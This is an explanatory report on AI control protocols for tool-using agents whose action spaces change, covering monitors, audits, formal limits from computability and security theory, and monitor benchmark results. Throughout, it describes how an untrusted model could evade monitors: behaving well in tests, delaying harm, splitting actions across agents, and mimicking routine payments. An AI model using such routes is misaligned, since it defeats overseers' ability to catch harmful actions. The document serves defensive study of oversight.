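# Can control protocols work when an untrusted model's action space is open-ended?

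## What control protocols are and how agents get their tools

A control protocol is a procedure meant to keep the use of an AI model safe even if the model works against the people who oversee it. The protocol can include monitoring what the model does, sampling the same step several times, sending part of the model's work to a careful reviewer, or blocking a step before it takes effect. The term is related to control in engineering, which *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) describes as regulating a running system, often through feedback, so that it behaves as intended despite disturbances. A thermostat, for example, corrects for changes in the weather. In AI control, the disturbance can come from the model itself, which may be clever enough to take the protocol into account.

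### Agents, untrusted models and the measures around them

Most of the interest in such protocols concerns agents. An agent is an AI model that repeatedly calls tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, a guide from the AI developer Anthropic, similarly defines agents as models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is a function that software around the model runs on request, such as one that searches a mailbox or edits a file. A tool call is a request to run a named tool with given arguments. The model itself produces only text, and it affects the outside world when the software carries out its tool calls.

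An agent's tools matter as much to safety as its model does. Stein (2026), in *How are AI agents used?*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, argues that tools define an agent's action space, the set of actions it can take. In one of Stein's examples, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user enables a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with login details, or a code-execution tool with access tokens. Stein also distinguishes the inclination to misbehave, which depends on the underlying model, from the ability to do damage, which depends on the tools. For example, an agent with only reasoning tools can deceive its user but cannot send a payment.

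An untrusted model is one that its overseers treat as though it might act against them. The label reflects their caution, so even a model that always behaves well can be untrusted. The possibility that a model is working against its overseers changes what counts as a good safeguard. If tests resemble real use, an ordinary software fault appears in both at roughly the same rate. But a model working against its overseers might behave well in every test and in nearly all of its real work, and take a harmful action only in the one run where it would matter.

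Control protocols combine a few measures, the first of which is usually a monitor. A monitor is a program, model or person that judges an agent's actions from some record of them, in order to catch harmful actions, if possible before they take effect. The fullest record in common use is the trace, which lists the messages, tool calls and tool results of one run in order. The monitors that Casper and Mindermann mention include filters, event loggers and anomaly detectors, which can work on a system's inputs, outputs, written reasoning or internal activity. They also warn that monitors are imperfect and can be attacked. They describe one line of research in which people and weaker but relatively trusted models watch a stronger, untrusted model, so the monitor may well be less capable than the model it watches.

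Resampling means drawing several candidate actions from the model in the same situation, then comparing them to spot a harmful action or choosing a harmless one to replace it. This can only help if the model does not produce the same harmful action every time.

An audit is a careful review of a run or a tool, used to settle cases that quicker checks leave in doubt. Audits take time, often that of skilled people. The audit budget is the number of runs or tools that overseers can audit in a given period. This number is limited, so a protocol's designers must decide which ones to audit. Typically, the monitor scores how suspicious each action is, the protocol blocks or resamples the most suspicious actions, and overseers audit the runs with the highest remaining scores.

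### How a tool reaches the model

An operator, the person or organisation that runs an agent, can write the agent's tools or use tools made by others. Operators usually connect agents to others' tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. ("Protocol" here means a format for messages between programs, not a control protocol.) The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three participants. The host is the AI application. A server is a program that offers tools, and it can run on the same machine as the host or on a supplier's computers. A client is a component of the host that maintains the connection to one server, and the host has a separate client for each server.

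An exchange begins with discovery. The client sends the server a request called `tools/list`, and the server returns a definition for each tool on offer. The definition contains a name, a description in ordinary language and a schema, which is a formal statement of the arguments that the tool accepts. For a tool that looks up bank transactions it could read:

```json
{
  "name": "get_transactions",
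  "description": "List payments on a company account between two dates",
  "inputSchema": {
    "type": "object",
    "properties": {
      "account": { "type": "string" },
      "from": { "type": "string" },
      "to": { "type": "string" }
    },
    "required": ["account", "from", "to"]
  }
}
```

The host gathers the definitions from all connected servers into a single registry and makes it available to the model. The model reads the names, descriptions and schemas next to the user's request, picks a tool and fills in the arguments. The client then sends the call to the server:

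```json
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "get_transactions",
    "arguments": {
      "account": "operating",
      "from": "2026-11-01",
      "to": "2026-11-30"
    }
  }
}
```

The server runs its code and returns a result, in this case a list of November's payments. The host adds the result to the conversation, the model reads it, and the loop repeats.

It matters for oversight that the model chooses tools by reading text about them. The agent receives the server name, tool name, description, parameter schema and any risk labels the supplier has attached. It doesn't need to see the code behind a tool, and the operator can't inspect that code either if the server runs on someone else's computers. *MCP-Eco* (2026), a dataset of servers and the projects that use them, points out that the quality of a description can therefore change what an agent does. A badly worded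 description can send the agent to a different tool, whereas a badly worded comment in ordinary software confuses the next programmer without changing how the program behaves.

The other feature is that every call passes through the host on its way out, which makes the host a natural place for a control protocol to intervene. The host can hold a call, show it to a monitor or a person, and release or refuse it. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* specification recommends, but does not require, that a human always be able to deny a call, and the standard leaves the arrangements to whoever builds the application. The project's July 2026 release (Model Context Protocol, 2026) added a second place to intervene. Calls that travel over the web now carry the tool's name in a header, so a gateway on the network can authorise calls by name without opening the message.

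Application builders use these openings unevenly. In *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026) examined 1,723 applications on GitHub and found that 90.8% keep logs and 77.2% let the user switch servers or tools on and off. Only 37.2% block a tool call until it is approved. In most of the others, the model can run any enabled tool unconditionally. Logs still allow an audit afterwards, but that helps much less with a bank transfer than with a file edit that someone can reverse.

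### Fixed lists in tests, changing lists in use

Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports that by July 2026 developers were downloading the standard's software kits more than 400 million times a month, a fourfold rise within the year. The figure reflects how much developers are building, but it does not reliably indicate how often agents act. As Stein cautions about a similar count, one installation may lead to no tool calls or to thousands.

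Counts of tools give a better idea of what an operator can connect. Tang, Chen and Xiao (*Understanding the Hierarchical Structure and Functional Landscape of the Model Context Protocol*, 2026) collected listings from 17 marketplaces, removed duplicates and extracted 1,328,233 tool definitions from the source code of public servers. They found 18 tools just for sending email through Gmail. Companies maintain some of these and individual developers maintain the rest, and the underlying projects were last updated 15 to 480 days earlier. An operator who wants an agent to send email this way therefore also has to choose a supplier.

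Tool use has also shifted towards tools that change things. Stein sorted 177,436 public tools into perception tools, which read data, reasoning tools, which analyse it, and action tools, which directly modify something outside the agent. Between November 2024 and February 2026, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads, although they made up only 36% of the tools available. Most action tools support medium-stakes work such as editing files, but Stein singles out financial transactions as an area where potentially high-stakes actions are growing fast.

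Tests of control protocols, by contrast, usually fix the tools in advance. This helps experimenters count missed harms, because they have to know beforehand what a harmful action would look like, and that is far easier with a short, familiar list. General tests of agent ability also use a fixed set of tools. Among the benchmarks that Tang and colleagues compare, MCP-Bench covers 250 tools from 28 servers and MCP-Atlas covers 220 tools from 36. Casper and Mindermann's companion report on agents adds that a running agent's behaviour is difficult to predict from pre-deployment tests alone. The report makes this point about agents in general, without considering new tools.

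The evidence on what happens to a control protocol when the list of tools can change is therefore largely indirect and comes from several fields. Security theory covers which rules an observer can enforce, given what it can see and stop. Runtime verification, which checks a running program against a stated rule, covers what a partial record of events can establish. Sampling statistics limits what a given number of draws or reviews can establish, and measurements of public tools show how many there are and how they differ. Theorems apply even to tools that nobody has written yet if their assumptions hold, while measurements need fewer assumptions but describe only the tools that were counted, which in Stein and in Tang and colleagues are public ones.

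### The accounts agent

A company runs an agent that handles its accounts. The company's own engineers wrote the agent's twelve tools. They include `read_inbox`, which fetches messages from the accounts mailbox, `get_transactions`, defined above, and `send_money`, which pays a supplier. The agent does 10,000 runs a day. Each run is one task from start to finish, such as reading a supplier's bill, checking whether someone has already paid it, and paying it if not.

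The company treats the model as untrusted and has built a control protocol around it. A monitor reads the trace of every run. When a proposed payment looks odd, the protocol draws more candidates from the model and compares them, and a small team audits the runs that remain suspicious. Before the launch, the company tested the protocol with the twelve tools by planting harmful payments in some runs and measuring how many the monitor caught. It also measured the benign firing rate, the share of harmless runs that the monitor flags. This rate matters a lot at this volume. If nearly all runs are harmless, a rate of 1% produces about 100 false alarms a day, and the audit budget has to cover them.

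The company drew some guarantees from these tests. One might be statistical, such as that the monitor catches at least 95% of harmful payments like those in the test. Another might rest on the list of tools. Only `send_money`, out of the twelve tools, can move money out of the company, so a check on that tool covers every payment the agent can make.

Then the company connects an invoice server run by another firm. The client requests the server's tools, their definitions are added to the other twelve in the registry, and the model can call them from the next run onwards. These are external tools, meaning that someone other than the agent's operator supplies their code and metadata and can change both. Although the company has not changed the model, the monitor or any of its own tools, the model now chooses among all its tools, including the old ones, after reading text that the company did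 not write. The monitor also receives calls that appeared in none of its tests. If one of the new tools can settle an invoice directly, `send_money` is no longer the only tool that can move money out of the company.

Even if the invoice firm acts in good faith and its tools do exactly what their descriptions say, an untrusted model could still use one of them in a way that nobody tested. The company could rerun all its tests with the longer list of tools, but the firm may revise its tools the following week, and the company may have connected another server by then. In the meantime, the company needs to know which guarantees established for the original twelve tools still hold.

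## What makes an action space open-ended

People call an agent's action space open-ended for at least five reasons, and a safeguard that handles one may fail with another. For example, the company with the accounts agent could keep two lists. A list of names would cover the tools the agent may call freely, such as `get_transactions`, and those that need a check first, such as `send_money`. A list of effects would cover the changes the company wants to prevent, such as money going to an unapproved account, whichever tool causes them. To apply a list of effects, the company has to know what a call will do.

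### Five meanings of the term

An action space can be open-ended because its tools accept an unlimited range of arguments. *Klear-AgentForge* (2025), a paper on training agents, defines an agent's possible tool calls as every pair of a tool from a fixed set and arguments that the tool accepts. Even a single tool, `send_money`, allows more than 10²⁸ different calls if it takes a payment reference of 18 letters, digits and spaces. Both lists still work here, because every payment goes through `send_money` and the company can read the amount and the recipient from the arguments.

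A single tool can also have an unlimited range of uses. A tool called `run_code` runs whatever program the agent writes, and a command line or a web browser is nearly as flexible. A list of tool names can't distinguish a program that adds up a column from one that deletes the accounts, because both go through the same tool. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) analyses an approved list that includes such a tool. The agent requests only approved tools, but passes the dangerous program to one of them as data. Listing forbidden programs doesn't help either, since every program has endless variants that behave identically. A list of effects also fails if the company tries to apply it by reading the code in advance, but it can work if something observes the effects as they happen and can stop them.

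In other cases the set of tools grows while the agent is in use. This growth may soon depend less on human programmers. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6% of new tool servers in January 2025 and in 62% in February 2026. A list of tool names has no entry for a new tool. The company can refuse every unlisted tool, which is safe but delays useful ones until someone reviews them, or it can allow them unchecked. A list of effects doesn't need a new entry, because the company objects to the same payments as before, but someone still has to find out whether the new tool can make them.

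Tools can also have effects that differ from their descriptions, because of a mistake or a later change to the code. Suppose the invoice firm describes a tool as checking an invoice's status, but the tool also marks the invoice as approved. Checking the tool's name against the company's list would miss the approval, because the name still matches. A list of effects would miss it too if the company relies on the description to learn what the tool does.

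Finally, harmless calls can combine into a harmful sequence. One of the company's twelve tools, `edit_supplier`, might update a supplier's bank details. Updating details and paying suppliers are both routine, but an agent that enters the wrong details and then pays sends the money to a stranger. Both lists fail here if they cover calls one at a time. Franco and Gershenson prove more generally that any program can be split into two programs that each behave differently from the original but reproduce it when one runs on the other's output. If one agent requests both parts, a monitor that reads the agent's whole context has enough information to combine them, although recognising the result may still be hard. If two agents with separate monitors request one part each, neither monitor has enough information to reconstruct the original program.

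### A formal definition

Let Aₜ be the set of calls available to the agent at time t. Each call consists of a tool and an input, as in *HyperTool* (2026), a paper on how agents call tools. The set can change over time, whereas *Klear-AgentForge* fixes it in advance.

Let eₜ(a, w) be the effects of call a when the world is in state w. The state includes everything that could affect the outcome, such as account balances and suppliers' bank details. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) similarly treats a tool as a function that turns the current state and the call's arguments into a new state. The effects are the differences between the current state and the new one.

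Let k(a) be the action class, such as "payment" or "deletion", that the overseer assigns to call a. The overseer may be unable to classify some calls. An assignment is correct if the overseer would choose the same class after learning the call's actual effects.

The action space is open-ended relative to k if the agent keeps making new calls that k misclassifies or cannot classify, even as the overseer corrects k. A call counts as new if the agent has not made it before, if the tool behind it has changed, or if the agent makes it in a state of the world where it has different effects.

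The five meanings correspond to different parts of this notation:

| Meaning | What varies | List of names | List of effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited arguments | The inputs in Aₜ | Works | Works if the arguments reveal the effects |
| One tool with unlimited uses | The effects eₜ, depending on the input | Fails | Fails if applied by reading code in advance |
| New tools | The tools in Aₜ | Fails or blocks all new tools | Works once the overseer knows the new effects |
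| Misleading descriptions | The gap between k and eₜ | Fails | Fails if descriptions are the only evidence |
| Harmful combinations | The state w, which earlier calls have changed | Fails | Fails if it covers only single calls |

The definition depends on which classes the overseer needs. Stein's three classes of tools (perception, reasoning and action) are enough for a rule that a person must approve every use of an action tool, but not for a rule about payments above £1,000. An overseer could avoid all classification mistakes by putting every call in one class called "anything", but could not base a useful rule on that class.

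An open-ended action space isn't necessarily unsafe, because the overseer can block every call it can't classify, but the agent then loses any useful work those calls would have done. Misclassified calls are more dangerous because nothing alerts the overseer to the error.

### Hard cases

Chess has more possible games than anyone could list, but its action space is closed for an overseer who only wants to enforce the rules. A short program can classify any move in any position as legal or illegal. Sorting the same moves into winning and losing ones would be much harder, because the answer depends on every reply that could follow.

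An agent with 500 read-only tools also has a closed action space if the overseer's classes are "reads data" and "changes data", and if the tools only read. Adding another 500 such tools would not change this. But a confidentiality rule needs other classes. *SoK* (2025), a survey of trust and permissions in agents, points out that an agent with permission to read email could use it to summarise meeting notes or to extract password-reset links. And if a read-only tool runs on another firm's server, the arguments of each call leave the company, so an agent could disclose a customer's name by looking it up.

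If `run_code` is the agent's only tool, the list of tool names has one entry and never grows. The company can correctly classify every call as "runs a program", but this doesn't help it enforce a rule about payments. For that rule, the action space is open-ended unless the company can work out which programs make payments or intercept the payments.

A less obvious case is a tool that keeps its name while its description changes. If the code stays the same, each call has the same effects, so a correct assignment of calls to classes stays correct. But the model may make different calls, because it reads the description before choosing them. *HyperTool* represents this in its notation by making the model's choice depend on both the trace and the tools' specifications. If the supplier also changes the code, the same call can have new effects while the company's list still shows the old class.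 The company can correct its list after one such change, but if the supplier keeps making them, the action space becomes open-ended even though no tool has been added.

An agent that can only click and type has a fixed and fairly small set of calls. A screen of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has about two million places to click, and a keyboard adds roughly a hundred keys. But a click at the same point might cancel a payment on one screen and confirm it on another. An overseer who sees only the coordinates cannot classify the click, so the space is open-ended relative to that overseer's k. An overseer who also sees the button under the pointer can classify many more clicks, though a button's label can mislead, as a tool's description can.

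### Rice's theorem and arbitrary code

A theorem relevant to the `run_code` case shows that no checker can work out what every program will do just by reading it. Rice (1953) proved this result in computability theory in *Classes of Recursively Enumerable Sets and Their Decision Problems*, which considers the sets of whole numbers that programs can list. If some of these sets have a property and others lack it, no procedure can always finish and give the correct answer when asked whether the set a program lists has that property.

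Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026), in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, restate the theorem for the actions that a program performs. Take any rule that judges programs only by their actions, and that permits some programs and forbids others. No procedure can apply the rule correctly to every program. The following example shows why:

```python
def task():
    run(puzzle)    # any program; it may never finish
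    send_money("new supplier", 50000)
```

Suppose `puzzle` only calculates and makes no payments. Then `task` makes a payment exactly when `puzzle` finishes. A checker that could always tell whether such a program makes a payment could therefore tell whether any puzzle finishes. Alan Turing's work in the 1930s showed that no procedure can do this for all programs.

Even a short, readable program can be hard to prove safe. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and performs a forbidden action if it finds one. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was unproved when the paper was written. In a test, the program checked every even number up to 2,000,004 without doing anything forbidden, but this doesn't show what it would do later.

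The theorem concerns only a single procedure for all programs, and Rice notes that there are "special methods for particular functions". An overseer can also restrict which programs are allowed. Amer and colleagues point out that if every program must finish within a number of steps that the checker can calculate from the program's text, the checker can run the program to completion. Restricting how programs are written doesn't help if they can still perform any computation. Pérez-Acle cites a restriction already in use, the verifier for eBPF, a way of adding small programs to the core of an operating system. The verifier rejects every program that it cannot prove safe, including some harmless ones.

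The theorem also concerns predictions made before a program runs. Amer and colleagues show that a monitor can perfectly enforce a ban on named actions if it sees every action and can stop each one before it happens. The monitor only has to recognise the next action, not predict all later ones. This doesn't work when the harm lies in the content of an ordinary action. If a program writes a file that another computer will run, the monitor would have to judge what that file will do before it runs, so the theorem applies again.

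The theorem also doesn't show how often a checker will be wrong. The undecidability of an agent's behaviour doesn't imply that nobody can quantify its risk in advance, although *SoK* argues that it does. Amer and colleagues explain that their results set no minimum on a checker's average error. Pérez-Acle tested 2.2 million random programs, leaving out those whose true status the experiment could not settle, and found that 1.6% were unsafe. Running each program for 64 steps missed two of the unsafe ones, and running it for 128 steps or more missed none. This is encouraging for ordinary mistakes, but it is much weaker evidence about an untrusted model, which doesn't write its programs at random and could delay a harmful action until after the test.

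### Whether an access right can leak

Some calls change what an agent or another user is allowed to do later, for example by sharing a folder or adding a user to an account. Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, studied whether a system's designers can predict the results of such changes. They represent a system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a user or a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Subjects count as objects too. Each cell lists the subject's rights over the object, such as the right to read it.

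A fixed set of commands changes the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or removes rights, or creates or destroys subjects or objects. One command might let a file's owner give someone else permission to read it. The question is whether any sequence of commands could put a given right in a cell that did not already contain it. Harrison and colleagues call this a leak, although a leak can be harmless if the owner intended it.

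They prove that the question is undecidable in general. Their proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer that can run any program. Subjects represent the cells of the machine's tape, rights record what is on the tape, and commands create new subjects when the machine needs more tape. A particular right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state, which no general procedure can predict. Each command is simple and contains no loops, so the difficulty comes entirely from how the commands combine.

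The question becomes decidable in some restricted systems, including those where each command makes only a single change. If such a system starts with s subjects, o objects and g kinds of rights, and a leak is possible, some sequence of at most g(s + 1)(o + 1) + 1 commands is enough to set it up. With 5 subjects, 20 objects and 4 kinds of rights, the limit is 505 commands. Harrison and colleagues admit that such systems are unrealistic. Even creating a file in their model of the UNIX operating system takes two changes, one to create the file and one to record its owner.

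Another restriction removes the commands that create subjects and objects. The table can then take only finitely many forms, so a procedure can in principle explore them all. But the problem is PSPACE-complete, meaning that it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, and the known methods can take time exponential in the size of the table. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, describes a more encouraging result from the same year. Jones, Lipton and Snyder designed a system in which the question can be answered in time proportional to the system's size. Subjects in that system can create new objects, so creation alone does not make the question undecidable.

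These results are a reason to give the accounts agent tools that cannot add users, pass on credentials or connect new servers, because the company then has a better chance of working out which rights the agent could acquire. But Harrison and colleagues assume a fixed set of commands, and the invoice firm can add a tool that amounts to a new one. The company would then have to repeat the analysis, because its answer would apply only to the commands it had analysed.

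### Does it matter that real action spaces are finite?

One objection is that every real action space is finite. Messages have a maximum length, programs time out and computers have limited memory, so results about unlimited programs may seem irrelevant.

The objection is right about decidability. Amer and colleagues note that if outputs have a maximum length, a perfect checker exists, because a finite table could list the correct answer for every output. But if a rule is undecidable in general, no algorithm can produce the right table for every maximum length, so the existence of a table doesn't give the overseer a way to find it.

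A time limit is more useful, since the overseer can run the program in isolation until the limit and see what it does. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this trial run on every program. The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code and then does the opposite of what the checker predicted. If the checker answers well before the time limit, its answer is wrong. A 30-second trial run is practical if the isolated copy behaves like the real system, which is hard to ensure when the program calls another firm's server. Without a time limit, a checker may need roughly 2ᵐ steps for a program that uses m bits of memory. For 64 bits, this would take almost 600 years at a billion steps a second.

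Whole agents raise the same difficulty. Franco and Gershenson consider an agent that remembers a fixed number of entries, each with a fixed number of possible values. If it remembers ten single-digit entries, a verifier that can only observe the agent's responses to different contexts may have to try 10,000,000,009 contexts before it can rule out a dangerous request. Even if the verifier can read the agent's full description, the problem is PSPACE-complete in the worst case.

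The size of an action space is also a poor guide to whether an overseer can classify calls. `send_money` allows more than 10²⁸ payment references, yet the company can classify every call to it as a payment. Clicking and typing involve only about two million different calls, but an overseer can't classify most of them without seeing the screen. The invoice server might add just three tools with short arguments, but the company can't classify calls to them until it knows which tools can move money.

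## What a monitor must see of an action and its history

The company can classify every call to `send_money` as a payment, but the class alone doesn't show whether a payment is harmful. A monitor has to judge that from its view, the part of the trace and its surroundings that it receives. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes a monitor by three things: its view, when it gives scores during a run, and the function that produces them. No scoring function can tell two actions apart if the view leaves out the difference between them.

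### Sufficient views

A monitor's view is sufficient for a rule if no case that breaks the rule looks the same as one that doesn't. A case is a proposed call, everything that happened before it, and the state of the world when the agent makes the call. Formally, if V(x) is the monitor's view of case x, the view is sufficient when V(x) ≠ V(y) for every x that breaks the rule and every y that does not.

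Suppose two runs of the accounts agent end with the same call:

```
send_money(account="60218837", amount=4200, reference="March")
```

In both runs the agent has read the inbox and looked up past transactions. In the first run, the lookup returned six earlier payments to account 60218837, which belongs to a supplier. In the second, it returned none to that account, and the number appears only in an email asking for the money. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pair from recorded banking tasks. The account numbers differ in that pair, but a monitor that sees only the final call still can't know which number belongs to the supplier.

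A monitor that receives only the final call gets the same text in both runs, so it has to flag both payments or neither. If it also receives the lookup result, it can flag the second payment and allow the first.

Even the whole trace can be insufficient. If a supplier phoned the accounts office yesterday with new bank details, a legitimate payment to the new account may leave the same trace as a fraudulent one. To tell them apart, the monitor would need a record of the phone call, but no tool produced one.

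A monitor's view can also become insufficient when the tools change. Suppose the invoice server adds a tool that the agent calls with `settle_invoice(invoice_id="8841")`. The call contains no account number, so a monitor that compares account numbers with past payments has nothing to compare. It needs the invoice firm's record linking invoice 8841 to an account, as well as the tool description that the agent read.

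### The cost of an insufficient view

A monitor with an insufficient view can still be useful if harmful and harmless cases rarely look alike. Let P₀ be the probability distribution of views in harmless cases and P₁ the distribution in harmful ones. The total variation distance d between them is the largest difference between P₁(R) and P₀(R) over all sets of views R. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap.

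Every monitor that gives a yes-or-no answer flags the views in some set R. Its false alarm rate is P₀(R), and its miss rate is 1 − P₁(R). Adding them gives

miss rate + false alarm rate = 1 − (P₁(R) − P₀(R)) ≥ 1 − d.

The inequality holds because P₁(R) − P₀(R) can't exceed d, the largest value that difference can take. A monitor that makes some decisions at random is an average of monitors that don't, so it obeys the same bound. The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) connect the bound to the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a basic result about statistical tests. The monitor with the smallest sum of error rates flags every view that is more probable in harmful cases than in harmless ones, and that sum is exactly 1 − d.

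If the monitor sees only the final call, d = 0 for the two payments above, so its miss rate and false-alarm rate add up to at least 100%. Flagging both payments gives a 0% miss rate and a 100% false-alarm rate. Flagging neither reverses those rates, and flipping a coin makes both 50%. If the monitor also sees the lookup result, d = 1 and both rates can be zero.

Most real views fall in between. Suppose 80% of harmful payments go to accounts that no lookup has returned, and so do 5% of harmless payments, because the supplier is new. If the monitor learns only whether a lookup returned the account, then d = 0.80 − 0.05 = 0.75. Flagging every payment to an account that no lookup returned misses 20% of harmful payments and flags 5% of harmless ones. These rates add up to 25%, the lowest total possible with this view. The company could halve the misses by also flagging a random half of the other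 payments, but someone would then have to review 52.5% of harmless payments instead of 5%.

Adding information to a view cannot reduce d, because the best possible monitor can ignore whatever doesn't help. A particular monitor may still perform worse with the extra information.

The bound also depends on which harmful cases occur. A company can estimate d from harmful payments it has planted or seen before, but an untrusted model may favour harmful actions that resemble routine ones. The distance for those actions could be much smaller than the estimate. For high-stakes actions, this is a reason to aim for a sufficient view and not just a large average distance.

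### Rules that a monitor of single runs can enforce

To enforce a rule, a monitor must also detect a violation early enough to stop it. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, worked out which rules allow this. His monitors watch a running program step by step and halt it just before a step that would break the rule. They have no information about what the program will do later or what it might have done in other circumstances.

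Schneider proves that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that some bad thing never happens. A safety property judges each run on its own, without comparing it with other runs. Every violation must appear after a finite number of steps, and nothing the program does afterwards can undo it. For the accounts agent, this separates the following rules:

| Rule | Can the monitor enforce it? | Reason |
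|---|---|---|
| Never pay an account that no earlier lookup returned | Yes | It can refuse the payment |
| Never send a message after reading the payroll file | Yes | It can refuse the message |
| Pay every valid invoice eventually | No | An unfinished run could still pay |
| Pay every valid invoice within 30 days | No | It can see the deadline pass but can't stop the clock |
| Never let salaries influence messages to suppliers | No | The answer depends on other possible runs |

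The last rule concerns information flow. Whether salaries influenced a message depends on what the agent would have written if the salaries had been different, and a single run contains only one set of salaries. The company could instead enforce the stricter rule in the second row, which would stop the agent from leaking salaries in messages but would also block harmless ones. Schneider points out that a monitor can always enforce a rule by enforcing a stricter one, the extreme case being a rule that permits no runs at all.

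The monitor for the second rule needs to remember only one fact:

```python
file_read = False

def check(step):
    global file_read
    if file_read and is_send(step):
        halt()
    if is_file_read(step):
        file_read = True
```

The guarantee depends on `is_send` recognising every way to send a message. Schneider warns that a program may contain many, "some obvious and others buried deep within the bowels of the target". An agent with external tools can also gain new ones. If the invoice server adds a tool for attaching notes to invoices, and the supplier can read the notes, the agent can send messages through them. The monitor's logic remains correct, but `is_send` misclassifies calls to the new tool until the company updates the function.

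Schneider also requires the monitor's input to match what the program does. An agent's monitor should therefore receive the executed calls and their actual results, because the agent's account can be wrong. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested 13 models with simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. Depending on the model, agents reported tool results without executing any call in 0% to 42.5% of traces. This happened largely because the surrounding software let a model write a tool request and a final answer together, then ended the run without making the call. Better software may lower these rates, but the host can avoid relying on the agent's account by recording each call as it executes it.

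The 30-day rule shows a gap in Schneider's result, because it is a safety property that no monitor can enforce. *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) closes the gap by separating actions that a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe, and gives conditions that identify exactly which rules are enforceable. For example, a monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three minutes after a failed attempt, because it can refuse logins during that time. It can't enforce a rule that every request receives a reply within three minutes, because the passing of time breaks that rule and the monitor can't prevent it.

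External tools move some actions from the first group to the second. The company can refuse a call to the invoice server, but once it allows the call, it can't control what the server does. If the server pays the invoice overnight, the company may not see the payment until afterwards. The monitor therefore needs enough information to judge the payment before the call leaves the host.

A monitor that watches several runs at once can enforce some further rules. *Runtime Enforcement of Hyperproperties* (2022) describes a prototype that compares parallel runs to enforce an information-flow rule called observational determinism. Under this rule, runs with the same public inputs must have the same public outputs. According to the paper, halting a run can itself reveal information, so shutting the system down isn't always enough to protect privacy. With agents, harmless runs would also often break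 the rule, because a model may word the same message differently each time.

### What recorded runs allow a monitor to check

Kekatos and colleagues tested how well a monitor can enforce rules about history using existing traces. They replayed recorded runs through MonPoly rather than running any agents. The program checks logs against rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order and timing of events.

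The runs came from three public collections. AgentDojo contains runs in which an attacker plants text in an email or another tool result to redirect the agent. STAC contains 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless one at a time but end in a harmful step. R-Judge contains 571 agent records, 301 labeled unsafe and 270 labeled safe.

Kekatos and colleagues wrote five general rules, each of which requires an earlier approval for one class of action. The classes are destructive actions such as deletion, disabling a protection, committing money, sending data out, and changing a device or configuration. The rule for destructive actions reads

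□∀a. (destructive(a) → ◆approved(a)),

which means that at every point in the run, if action a is destructive, an approval for a came earlier.

In AgentDojo's runs with GPT-4o, the rules flagged 1,354 of 1,931 successful attacks (70.1%) and 36 of 123 benign runs (29.3%). The rate for benign runs is uncertain because the sample is small (95% confidence interval: 22.0% to 37.8%). Kekatos and colleagues conclude that the rules could help select runs for human review but shouldn't block actions automatically.

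The rules performed this way mainly because AgentDojo's runs contain no approvals. The condition about an earlier approval was never met, so the monitor flagged every action in a risky class, just as a simple keyword filter would have. Such a filter can't separate attacks from ordinary work that includes paying bills and sending email.

On STAC, the rules flagged the final harmful step in 347 of the 483 chains, or 71.8%. STAC has no benign runs, so the false alarm rate can't be measured on it. Three other monitoring programs, one of them with a mathematically verified core, flagged the same 347 chains, so a software fault is unlikely to explain the misses. On R-Judge, the rules flagged only 23.6% of unsafe records and 16.3% of safe ones. Most harm in R-Judge lies in the meaning of text, such as bad advice or a privacy leak, and the rules don't examine meaning.

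The remaining 136 STAC chains ended with actions outside the five classes, such as editing a spam filter, changing a calendar or adding text to an existing document. A monitor has no rule to apply to an action that fits none of its classes. More classes would help with these actions, but an open-ended set of tools can keep producing new ones that no class covers.

Sorting tools into classes also introduced errors. The monitor sorted them by keywords in their names, and Kekatos and colleagues compared the results with their own hand labels for 54 tools. The main class matched for 47 of them. Of the risky classes the monitor assigned, 90% were correct, and it found 84% of the risky classes in the hand labels.

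The keyword `ack`, short for "acknowledge", was meant to identify approvals, but early on it also matched tools with "slack" in their names. Inviting someone to the messaging service Slack counted as an approval and suppressed every later rule in that run. Correcting this and a similar error raised detection from 61.6% to 70.1%. The researchers could find these errors because they had a fixed set of names to inspect, but an operator who uses external tools has to repeat the inspection whenever a supplier adds or renames a tool.

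But correct classes alone don't solve the problem. When Kekatos and colleagues replaced the 54 tools' keyword classes with hand labels, detection rose to 79.9%, but the rate at which the monitor fired on benign cases rose to 43.9%, so the gap between the two rates shrank from 40.8 to 36.0 percentage points. The monitor recognised more risky actions but still couldn't tell which were harmful.

### Adding the recipient's history

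Kekatos and colleagues then varied what the monitor could see on AgentDojo's banking tasks. They started with the type of action and added the recipient's history, so that the rule flagged a transfer only if the recipient had not appeared in earlier account data. They also considered views that included approvals, times and states.

| Monitor's view | Successful attacks flagged | Benign runs flagged | Difference |
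|---|---|---|---|
| Type of action | 79.2% | 44.0% | 35.2 points |
| Type of action and recipient's history | 70.0% | 24.0% | 46.0 points |
| The same, with approvals | Not testable | Not testable | – |
| The same, with approvals, times and states | Not testable | Not testable | – |

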